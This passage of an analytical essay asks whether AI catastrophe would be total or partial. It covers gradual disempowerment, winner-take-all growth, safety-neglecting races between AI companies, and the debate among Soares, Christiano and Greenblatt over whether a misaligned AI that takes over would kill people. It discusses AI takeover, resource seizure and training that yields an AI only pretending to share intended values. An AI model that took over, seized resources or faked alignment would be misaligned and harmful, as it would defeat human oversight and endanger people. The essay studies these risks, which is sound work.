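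Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate almost impossible, homes are full of devices that criminals can hack, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems is fatal, but then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and nobody can agree on what is happening. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

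This scenario includes harms of many sizes, and people would get plenty of warning. It still ends in total collapse, because the earlier damage leaves society unable to absorb the last shock. The intermediate harms are stages on the way to that outcome, so they don't add to the middle share.

The accumulative hypothesis explains how failures would spread much better than it explains why nobody could recover. Many past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which grew from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. But the pandemic only shows how fast a shock can spread, and the world recovered from it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the initial failure, its spread and the loss of any realistic means of recovery each need a separate explanation.

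*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different slow path, one that needs neither a triggering event nor an AI that seeks power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, whose wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century and give them money to spend as customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Oil-rich states that depend less on their citizens' taxes can be less responsive to them.

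If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, the dependence ends. Companies that keep humans making decisions lose to companies that don't, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Each step may seem sensible to the people taking it, and every AI may do what its owner asks. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

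Kulveit and colleagues think that using one institution to correct another, as people normally would, could backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Citizens then live on state payments, and the state no longer needs their work. If it later stops serving them, they can't threaten to strike, and AI-run police may be able to stop a protest before it starts.

The paper distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AIs have outbid them for land and energy. The paper compares relative disempowerment to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states. This intermediate outcome has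 lasted, so anyone who predicts total loss has to explain why the process would continue beyond it.

Some people do expect it to continue. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction.

### When erosion stops halfway

As people lose influence, they have more reason to resist but less power to do it. A toy model with invented numbers shows how these two effects can combine. Let h be the share of influence that people still have, and suppose that AI takes away 2 percentage points a year. Suppose also that people win back

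12 × h × (1 − h)

points a year. They win back nothing when h is 1, because they have lost nothing yet, and nothing when h is 0, because they have no means left.

If people start with full influence, it falls to about 79%, where losses and gains are equal, and stays there. This is a lasting intermediate outcome. Losses and gains are also equal at about 21%, but that balance is unstable. If influence is slightly above 21%, it climbs back to 79%, and if it is slightly below, it eventually falls to zero.

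Now suppose AI takes away 3.2 points a year. People can win back at most 3 points a year, when h is 50%, so their influence eventually falls to zero. But the decline takes about 170 years, and h is between 60% and 40% for half of that time. Several generations could reasonably believe that the world had settled into a compromise between people and AI.

They could also save themselves. If they cut the losses back to 2 points a year when h was 40%, their influence would recover to 79%, but the same cut would come too late if they waited until h was 20%.

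Environmental researchers know this pattern well. *Setting up the physical principles of resilience* (2026) describes how gradual change can wear down a system's resilience until it shifts into a new state, and how feedback then makes the shift difficult or impossible to reverse. *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements* (2025) adds that such a shift takes time, and a system may briefly cross a threshold without tipping.

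*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies a similar idea to human skills. It proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which rebuilding lost expertise would cost so much that institutions would keep using AI instead. Nobody has measured such a threshold, and Kulveit and colleagues say that finding the tipping points is an open research question.

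A threshold of this kind would turn some partial failures into total ones. In the ten-sector example with a correlation of 0.5, suppose people could never recover once seven sectors had failed. The chance of total loss would rise from 3% to 12%, and the chance of partial failure would fall from 43% to 34%.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, relies on feedback that makes things worse and leaves out feedback that would slow or reverse the decline. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so the process could branch, stop or reverse. This is a fair criticism of Kasirzadeh's scenario, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, mainly to explain why it would fail. More resistance also doesn't guarantee a mild outcome. Jedlička expects that the mere anticipation of advanced AI could cause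 major social conflict.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AIs are well aligned, disempowerment would probably stop with a small group of people in control. Owners of capital would still receive income even if nobody earned wages. Truthful AI advisers would warn the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies, and those leaders would be few enough to reach a deal. The essay's guess is that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. But ownership may protect people less than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

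According to the same essay, people should handle slow problems better because they can study the problems as they develop and use AI to help. But the essay also gives a reason why extra time might not lead to a middling result. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AIs are somewhat misaligned but not trying to seize power, and that condition may not last. Over the years, millions of AIs would work on alignment. If they were aligned well enough to make progress, each generation could improve the alignment of the next; otherwise, the work would stall or they might sabotage it. The essay calls these outcomes "two basins of attraction", although it acknowledges that an intermediate level of misalignment might persist.

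## Competition with a single winner

Feedback can also widen the gap between rivals. In a winner-take-all process, the company with the best AI might attract the most customers, use the revenue to buy the most chips, and use the chips to build an even better AI.

A winner-take-all process widens the lead without changing the exponent in the contest formula. If it runs for long enough, one side ends up with nearly all the control, even if control is proportional to power. Such a process differs from a decisive advantage, which concerns what a side can do with the power it already has.

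### When bigger economies grow faster

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) describes an economic version of this process, which he calls speculative. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that starts eight times larger than the other stays eight times larger.

Davidson thinks that AI able to do all human work, mental and physical, could change this. A rich country today can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. If machines did the work, it could, and the new workers would produce more output to spend on still more workers. Growth would then keep speeding up. (He notes that most economists don't expect a large acceleration.) His graphs use the equation

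Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant for the strength of the feedback, unrelated to the exponent in the contest formula. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms.

Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40, which gives the leader 60% of their combined output. When kt reaches 0.015, they have grown to 600 and 100, and the leader has about 86%. When kt reaches 0.0166, they stand at 15,000 and 119, and the leader has about 99%.

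Soon afterwards, at kt = 1/60, the leader's output becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being true before then. The leader's advantage depends on how much it can grow before that happens. If the leader starts with r times its rival's output and grows G-fold, the equation implies that it ends with 1 + G(r − 1) times its rival's output. A leader that starts with 60% of their combined output has to grow 16-fold to reach 90%, and 196-fold to reach 99%.

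The table shows how this changes a forecast that starts far from all-or-nothing, assuming that control is proportional to output and that the initial lead is as uncertain as in the earlier contest example.

| Growth of the leader | Initial lead needed for a 90% share | Middle share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 times the rival's output | 97% |
| 10-fold | 1.8 times | 44% |
| 100-fold | 1.08 times | 6% |
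| 1,000-fold | 1.008 times | 0.6% |

If world output grows 100-fold, an initial lead of 8% is enough to determine the outcome almost entirely. That would be an enormous increase, but one that people who expect explosive growth from AI do predict.

### Trade, supply chains and copying

When real countries trade, their growth depends on the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if it cut itself off, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

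Davidson thinks a lead in AI could bring the United States to that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the US share to about 70%. The eightfold rise here applies to the ratio of US output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, because multiplying the US share of 25% by eight would give more than 100%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

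A second objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Making chips takes many essential steps in different countries, and without trade the United States would have to rediscover how the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. But if everyone's output fell by the same proportion, the leader would keep its share, and with output doubling every year or even every week it would soon recover. It could also end trade gradually, or threaten to end it in order to negotiate better terms.

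This answer depends on the losses being about equal. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of it while the rest of the world lost half, the two would end up with equal output.

Davidson finds a third objection much more convincing, which is that the leader has to invent new technology while everyone else can copy it. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting technology that already existed. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with computing power. Companies can also train their models on the outputs of a rival's model, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

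Ordinary business would spread the technology even without theft. An American AI company would have plenty of machine intelligence to sell, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are abroad. Its AIs might therefore show German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. If several American companies competed for such deals, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit.

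To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Davidson doubts the United States as it works now could organise this. He thinks a small group might, if it had seized power and used obedient AIs to run the government. A US-led bloc might also do it to keep authoritarian countries behind, by extending its current restrictions on chip exports.

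The last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. People who foresee this may prefer not to form the first bloc. Davidson does not find this objection very persuasive, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

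He concludes that a country or bloc with more than half of world output could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it blocked the spread of technology. He is unsure whether anyone would manage that.

One reply to the objection about copying is that ordinary copying may be too slow during explosive growth. Suppose a follower always reaches the leader's output six months later. If output doubles every 30 years, the leader is 1.2% ahead. If it doubles every year, the leader is 41% ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader's output is 64 times the follower's and makes up 98% of their combined output.

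This reply assumes that copying still takes six months even when everything else has sped up. AI could help followers copy faster too, and the German robots in Davidson's example would need no copying at all. The lead is also temporary, because once growth slows, a follower six months behind catches up within six months.

### Resources in space

A leader could keep rivals from catching up if it used its temporary lead to gain a permanent advantage. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the solar system's energy would have a far larger economy than any on Earth.

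Davidson separates two versions of this argument. In the first, countries claim space in proportion to their output. A country with 60% of output gets 60% of the solar system, so its share does not grow, but a country that had already reached 90% would keep 90% even after its rivals matched its technology. In the second, the race into space favours whoever arrives first, so a country with 60% of output could take more than 90% of the resources. Davidson considers this plausible but leaves the question open. He deliberately sets aside the possibility that other countries would see what was at stake and use force to stop the leading country.

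He also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on advanced AI, and then more than half of the world's machines, buildings and other physical capital. The world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company started with $1 trillion and doubled its capital every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AI matches people, and at that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible with the more capable AI that might soon follow. Any government would have strong reasons to intervene long before the company owned half of the world's capital.

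### What racers give up

A country could in principle outgrow the rest of the world without endangering anyone, but the race to become that country may still be dangerous because competitors can save time by neglecting safety.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race as a game between n teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability matters more to winning than reducing safety does.

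A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε. The gain and the loss are equal when

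s = μ / (en),

or when s is 1, if the formula gives a higher number. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, so it rises with the number of teams and with enmity.

The paper gives similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster in each case when μ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
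|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, has a particular reason to take risks, while a team without this information can only choose a level of safety that is right on average.

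In some cases, though, extra teams can reduce the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and extra teams make it less likely that a weak one wins. With μ at 10 and e at 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Knowing every team's capability can also be safer than knowing only one's own, when both capability and enmity matter little. With two teams, μ at 1 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% if teams know everyone's capability and 56% if they know only their own.

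The game shows how competition might change the probabilities of success and disaster. It isn't evidence that outcomes are all-or-nothing, because every race in it ends in one or the other by assumption.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons companies might go too fast. Each wants to beat the others to a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the risk its speed creates. In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. The contest for the prize accounts for roughly two-thirds of the difference, or 44% if the starting risk is 25%.

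Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the contest so that companies would race at the assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts. The scenario also assumes that the danger ends once AI has surpassed the scientists.

Gan finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because a company gains nothing by hurrying when its rivals can use everything it discovers right away. This is consistent with the earlier result about information, which concerned knowing that a rival is close behind. That knowledge gives a company a reason to hurry. In practice, publication would slow companies less, since they publish late and keep some work private.

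A shared catastrophe may also deter racers less than its size suggests. In ordinary investment theory, a firm facing a large possible loss has good reason to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this reason disappears if the loss would fall on every racer, because each would then suffer it whoever moved first. The argument is strongest if the rival would be just as likely to cause the catastrophe. A company that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to stay ahead.

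### Reasons to race that are also reasons not to

States may race for military rather than commercial reasons. The case for a US race to superintelligence assumes that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. *The Manhattan Trap* doesn't defend either assumption, but argues that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

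If superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, China has a reason to attack the American project before it is finished. China might not attack if it didn't understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. The United States could try to keep the project secret, though the data centres would be hard to hide. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

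The same assumptions make loss of control more likely. A gradual improvement would probably not give anyone a decisive advantage, because rivals would see it coming and the technology would spread. The advantage therefore requires AI to improve extremely fast, which leaves methods of control the least time to catch up. And if the United States did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans, which could end the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

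This reasoning counts against Davidson's scenario too. Outgrowing the world through trade and investment is gradual and visible, so rivals would have plenty of time to copy the technology or attack.

*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that states face a trust dilemma, in which each should hold back if it thinks the other will. In its example, each of two states gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than one in nine.

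The result depends mostly on the value assigned to racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would not race. If it were 11, the state would race whatever its rival did, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A government that trusted its own engineers and thought it could win without a war might well choose a number like that. The paper argues that such a government would be wrong, given the paper's assumptions.

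The assumption of a decisive advantage may be false. In that case, according to Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, research could stall, or both sides could keep arming at a similar pace and settle into something like the Cold War, with proxy wars and a constant risk of a much larger one. A race could therefore lead to a long stand-off, and even a terrible war between the two powers might stop short of total loss.

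### How close the race was in late 2026

Davidson's process needs a leader that gets far ahead and stays there. No leading AI company is close to doing this. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index, and in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Google's best model was closer to the front than it had been since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

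Which model leads also depends on the task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that Astra performed at a record level in mathematics but trailed an Anthropic model in software engineering.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the leading private models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177. The gap is larger in hacking, which Barry estimates at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

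Technology also seems to spread despite a very unequal supply of chips. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Yet *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

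Falling costs help followers as well. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the same result costs less than a third as much after six months. But this is the price of using AI, not of building the next model, and the leaders benefit from cheaper AI too. Lower prices therefore spread today's abilities widely without necessarily helping followers catch up.

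This evidence counts against a single winner under present conditions. It is much less informative about explosive growth. If output doubled every month, a follower 93 days behind would have about one-eighth of the leader's output. The comparisons also mostly cover public models, and a company could be further ahead with models it has not released.

Because the race is close, companies are reluctant to slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that competition can drive companies to neglect safety, but argues that a leading company can also pull its rivals towards better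 practices, because they compete for the same staff and customers. He concedes that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

Anthropic, on its own, delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called this "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, perhaps slightly more, because other research continues meanwhile.

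Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research. The same forecasters expect that if it kept doing this while AI took over AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes as a legal requirement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

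Companies have shown some voluntary restraint despite competition, but not much so far. Gan finds that when one company slows to the pace companies would keep if they coordinated, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring.

### Extreme power without extreme harm

A winner-take-all process makes the distribution of power extreme, but does not by itself make harm extreme. In the example that began with a 60/40 split, the smaller economy's share falls from 40% to about 1% while its output almost triples. Its people could be far richer than before and have almost no say in the world's affairs. Whether they suffer depends on the winner, which could either support them generously or take what they have.

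Competition can also cause harm by making racers less cautious, even if nobody ever wins. This does not necessarily make outcomes more all-or-nothing. In the earlier example of three critical tries, suppose half of all failures are survivable and racing raises the chance of failure per try from 5% to 20%. The chance of total loss then rises from 7% to 27%, but the chance of an intermediate outcome also rises, from 7% to 22%.

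Close competition keeps power divided for longer, but it also gives rivals the strongest reasons to cut corners on safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, when the teams know one another's capabilities and enmity is at its maximum, the winner's level of safety equals its lead in capability, up to 1. A winner with a lead of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and one with a lead of 0.1 has a 90% chance. A team far enough ahead to concentrate power can be careful and still win, though it may choose not to be. The leading AI companies are close rivals now.

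## Whether losing control would mean losing everything

People who win the contest for control may treat the losers well. Arguments about AI takeover usually assume that a misaligned AI would not do the same, and that humanity would lose nearly everything of value. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the usual reasoning for this before criticising it.

The reasoning starts with competition for resources. Suppose one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Making everything a red cube would satisfy both, but each project takes energy, and if there isn't enough for both, the two people are rivals. In the same way, an AI with an open-ended aim has a use for every resource it can reach, including those people need to live.

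The rest of the argument is that if the AI's values are even slightly wrong, the future it builds with those resources will be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. This is separate from the claim about resources, because an AI could kill everyone and then build a civilisation that people would have admired.

Grace doubts that useful AIs need open-ended aims. An AI could make clever plans to keep Walmart profitable without trying to manipulate everyone's brains, because its designers didn't give it that kind of behaviour. An AI whose only aim is to win its current timed chess game has no reason to use that time gathering resources to play better chess. These are good points about whether AIs will try to take over, but they are less comforting about what happens after a takeover, since the AIs that seize the world will mostly be ones with far-reaching aims.

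### How wrong the values have to be

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile. In one of his examples, an AI has human values except that it lacks a sense of boredom, so it might fill the future with repetitions of a single perfect moment.

Grace replies that this example removes a whole component of human values, so it is little evidence about smaller errors. A face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never do. Leaving out boredom is like the child's mistake, the kind a person makes when trying to list human values. Grace suspects that writing such a list was closer to how people expected to build AI in 2009, before systems learned so much from examples.

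A toy calculation shows why the size of the error matters. Suppose the value of a future depends on ten components, each scored from 0% to 100%. An AI that scores 0% on one component and 100% on the other nine achieves 90% of the possible value if we average the scores, but none of it if we multiply them, as in the boredom example.

| How well the AI does on ten components | Value if scores are averaged | Value if scores are multiplied |
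|---|---|---|
| One missing, the other nine perfect | 90% | 0% |
| All 99% right | 99% | 90% |
| All 90% right | 90% | 35% |
| All 50% right | 50% | 0.1% |

Even if the components of value multiply together, the future falls in the middle of the value scale when the AI gets every component between roughly 80% and 99% right. Fragile value therefore makes outcomes nearly all-or-nothing only if AIs rarely make errors of that size.

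Grace also points out that people's values differ, and might still differ after long reflection. Putting an AI with values in the human range in charge of the future would be no worse, on average, than putting a stranger in charge. That could still be a huge loss to someone who thinks a future shaped by their own values would be vastly better. Grace couldn't describe a slight difference in values that would be disastrous. For example, it is hard to see why an AI that cared a little more about satisfaction than joy would be disastrous.

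There are two reasons to doubt that an AI's values will be as accurate as AI-generated faces. The first, which Grace accepts, is that training might produce an AI that only pretends to have the intended values, in which case its real ones could be almost anything. The second comes from a commenter on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). What an AI cares about may coincide with people being alive and well while the AI is weak, but no longer do so once it can optimise much harder. An image generator produces typical faces rather than searching every possible image for the one that scores highest on an imperfect measure of what a face is. A superintelligence might search that way for whatever best satisfies its values, and then small errors in them could matter a great deal.

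### Why an indifferent AI might kill people

Soares's essay describes an AI that doesn't care about people either way. Living things contain a lot of energy, and the AI would harvest it as long as doing so yielded more energy than it used. The option of mining asteroids wouldn't save anyone, because the AI could do both. It would also enclose the sun to collect its light, and the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, and the AI might find it easier to kill them than to guard against them.

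People might hope to trade with the AI instead. Soares answers that a sufficiently capable AI could take a person apart and use the atoms to build a better trading partner, or a machine that works without payment. The number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and the remaining ones are there because some people like them. One commenter noted that having several AIs in charge wouldn't necessarily help, because they could divide the universe among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another thought that people might still have something to offer if they had AI tools or enhanced intelligence of their own.

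On this view, people survive only if the AI cares about them. Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

### The price of sparing everyone

In a reply to the essay, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, not 99%. He thought Soares had ignored how little an AI would gain by killing everyone. Christiano guessed the gain was between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, mostly because keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by something like a month.

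With so few resources needed, even a very weak preference for or against people could decide the matter. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that on preserving nature, or on respecting gods whose existence they doubt. Christiano could imagine a 50% chance that an AI would care a little about the civilisation that created it, but he could not imagine the chance being as low as 10%.

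Soares answered that he had only meant to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he didn't expect this to save anyone. People who want to preserve nature might still change it deeply, for example to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI might similarly replace humanity with an improved imitation, which Soares would count as killing everyone.

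Another weakness in Christiano's argument is that a tiny share of the universe is still enormous. A reader of Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills. It gains 1,000 units from each star it uses itself and 10 from each star it lets people use. It would lose 8 billion units by killing 8 billion people, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing them. But it would not give people any stars beyond what they needed to survive.

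But 8 million stars may not be enough. At the bottom of Christiano's range, sparing humanity would take a trillionth of the AI's resources, which is 100 million stars if the AI can reach a billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each. This AI would then kill everyone, even though it dislikes killing people. Christiano's argument works much better if each extra star matters less to the AI than the one before, as extra money does to most people.

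Someone else might also reward the AI for sparing humanity. Aliens might want people to survive, and the AI might meet them later and gain from their goodwill. Christiano suggests that people who have kept control might simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell records of people's brains to aliens, but is sceptical of the more elaborate arguments. These arguments are very hard to test, and nobody in the exchange suggested relying on them.

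### How many people would die

Christiano thinks AIs are more likely to kill people because they are fighting one another than because they are indifferent to people. An AI that grows a few days faster than its rivals may end up with a much larger share of the universe, even though the total hardly changes, so it might wreck the Earth's climate in a hurry or seize resources that people need. A fairly weak AI might also carry out threats to make people surrender, or kill them because it had no other way to be sure they were harmless.

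These dangers are greatest when power is divided or the AI's victory is uncertain. An AI with an overwhelming advantage has less to fear from people and no rival to compete with. If one AI became completely dominant, people would be more likely to lose all control, but the AI would have fewer reasons to kill everyone. Soares thought this partly explained the disagreement, since he didn't expect long fights over resources.

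Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction. The estimate combines three causes.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| The AI wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |
| Taking power and keeping it, if industry has not already killed everyone | Not given; about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

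The largest risk comes from AIs building so much industry that they boil the oceans or break up the Earth for materials. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep people alive, but a 20% chance that a small motivation isn't enough. The AI might be impatient, for example, or in a race with other AIs that kept it from slowing down. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a 68% chance that people are protected, which Greenblatt rounds to 70%. A 30% chance that the AI cares considerably more about keeping people alive improves the odds slightly. Even if most AIs had no interest in rapid growth, the few that did could go ahead unless the others stopped them.

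Greenblatt calls the estimates low-effort and the topic very speculative. The reader with the example about stars put the chance that the AI would care even a little at 10% to 15% at most. Greenblatt agrees that everyone would die if an AI with all the power had no motivation to spare people, so the reader's figures imply at least an 85% chance of extinction. The gap between 25% and 85% comes almost entirely from different guesses about a hypothetical AI's motives.

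Greenblatt's average of 50% includes takeovers that kill some people but not everyone, so it isn't just an even split between killing everyone and killing nobody. The figures for industrial expansion imply a 10% chance of a disaster that kills about 70% of people. In an earlier comment on Soares's essay, Greenblatt suggested a 40% chance that a takeover would kill more than half of all people and a 20% chance that it would kill more than 99%. That leaves a 20% chance of a death toll between half and 99%, a range mostly in the middle of the harm scale.

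Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. A disease that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive. In 2025 RAND studied whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. It concluded that AI was currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). AI could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to do so, connected it to critical systems and let it make decisions. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist likewise concludes that extinction "wouldn't be that easy".

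RAND's finding is most relevant to an AI attacking a world that people still run. It is less reassuring about an AI that has already taken control. Such an AI could take as long as it liked, and it wouldn't need to hunt down survivors in remote places if its industry made the whole planet uninhabitable.

### A millionth of the universe

If an AI took over without killing anyone and left humanity a millionth of the resources within reach, people could still live in great comfort. With a billion galaxies available, they would get a thousand. The takeover would be harmless if measured by deaths, but people would have lost 99.9999% of what they could have had.

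Yudkowsky's forecasting question *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* combines the two scales. An outcome counts as okay only if it achieves at least 20% of the maximum attainable value and existing humans don't die or suffer some other awful fate. The one-millionth share easily meets the condition about deaths, but it would have to be 200,000 times larger to meet the condition about value.

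In an online discussion, one participant asked why 20% should be okay when 0.00002% was not, since even the smaller share would feel great. Someone replied that both amounts seem infinite to us now, but the difference would feel real to people living with the smaller one. Another reply called the 20% line "arbitrary and personal", the level at which a future seemed worth accepting given how bad things looked. A fourth participant felt that going from extinction to a millionth was a bigger improvement than going from a millionth to a fifth. If value is proportional to resources, the first improvement is about 200,000 times smaller than the second.

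A logarithmic scale comes closer to that feeling. If it runs from a single star to all the stars in a billion galaxies, a millionth of those stars is 70% of the way along.

Warnings can also mislead people if they don't distinguish deaths from lost value. A commenter on Soares's essay argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter compared telling them that everyone will almost certainly die, when the speaker is mainly worried about the galaxies, to a climate activist claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill every human. Soares rejected the accusation, saying that he did expect people to die and thought it unlikely that humanity would merely be confined to a small corner of the universe.

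The value scale has to count what the AI does with its own share too. Let h be the fraction of resources that people keep, and a the value of what the AI does with the rest, compared with the best possible use. If people use their share as well as possible, the value of the future is

h + (1 − h) × a.

When h is a millionth, this is almost exactly a. If the AI fills the universe with something worthless, the future is worth close to nothing even if everyone survives. If a is 30%, the future falls in the middle of the value scale even if everyone dies. The debate about survivors therefore matters a great deal for the harm scale but hardly at all for the value scale, where the fragility of value matters most.

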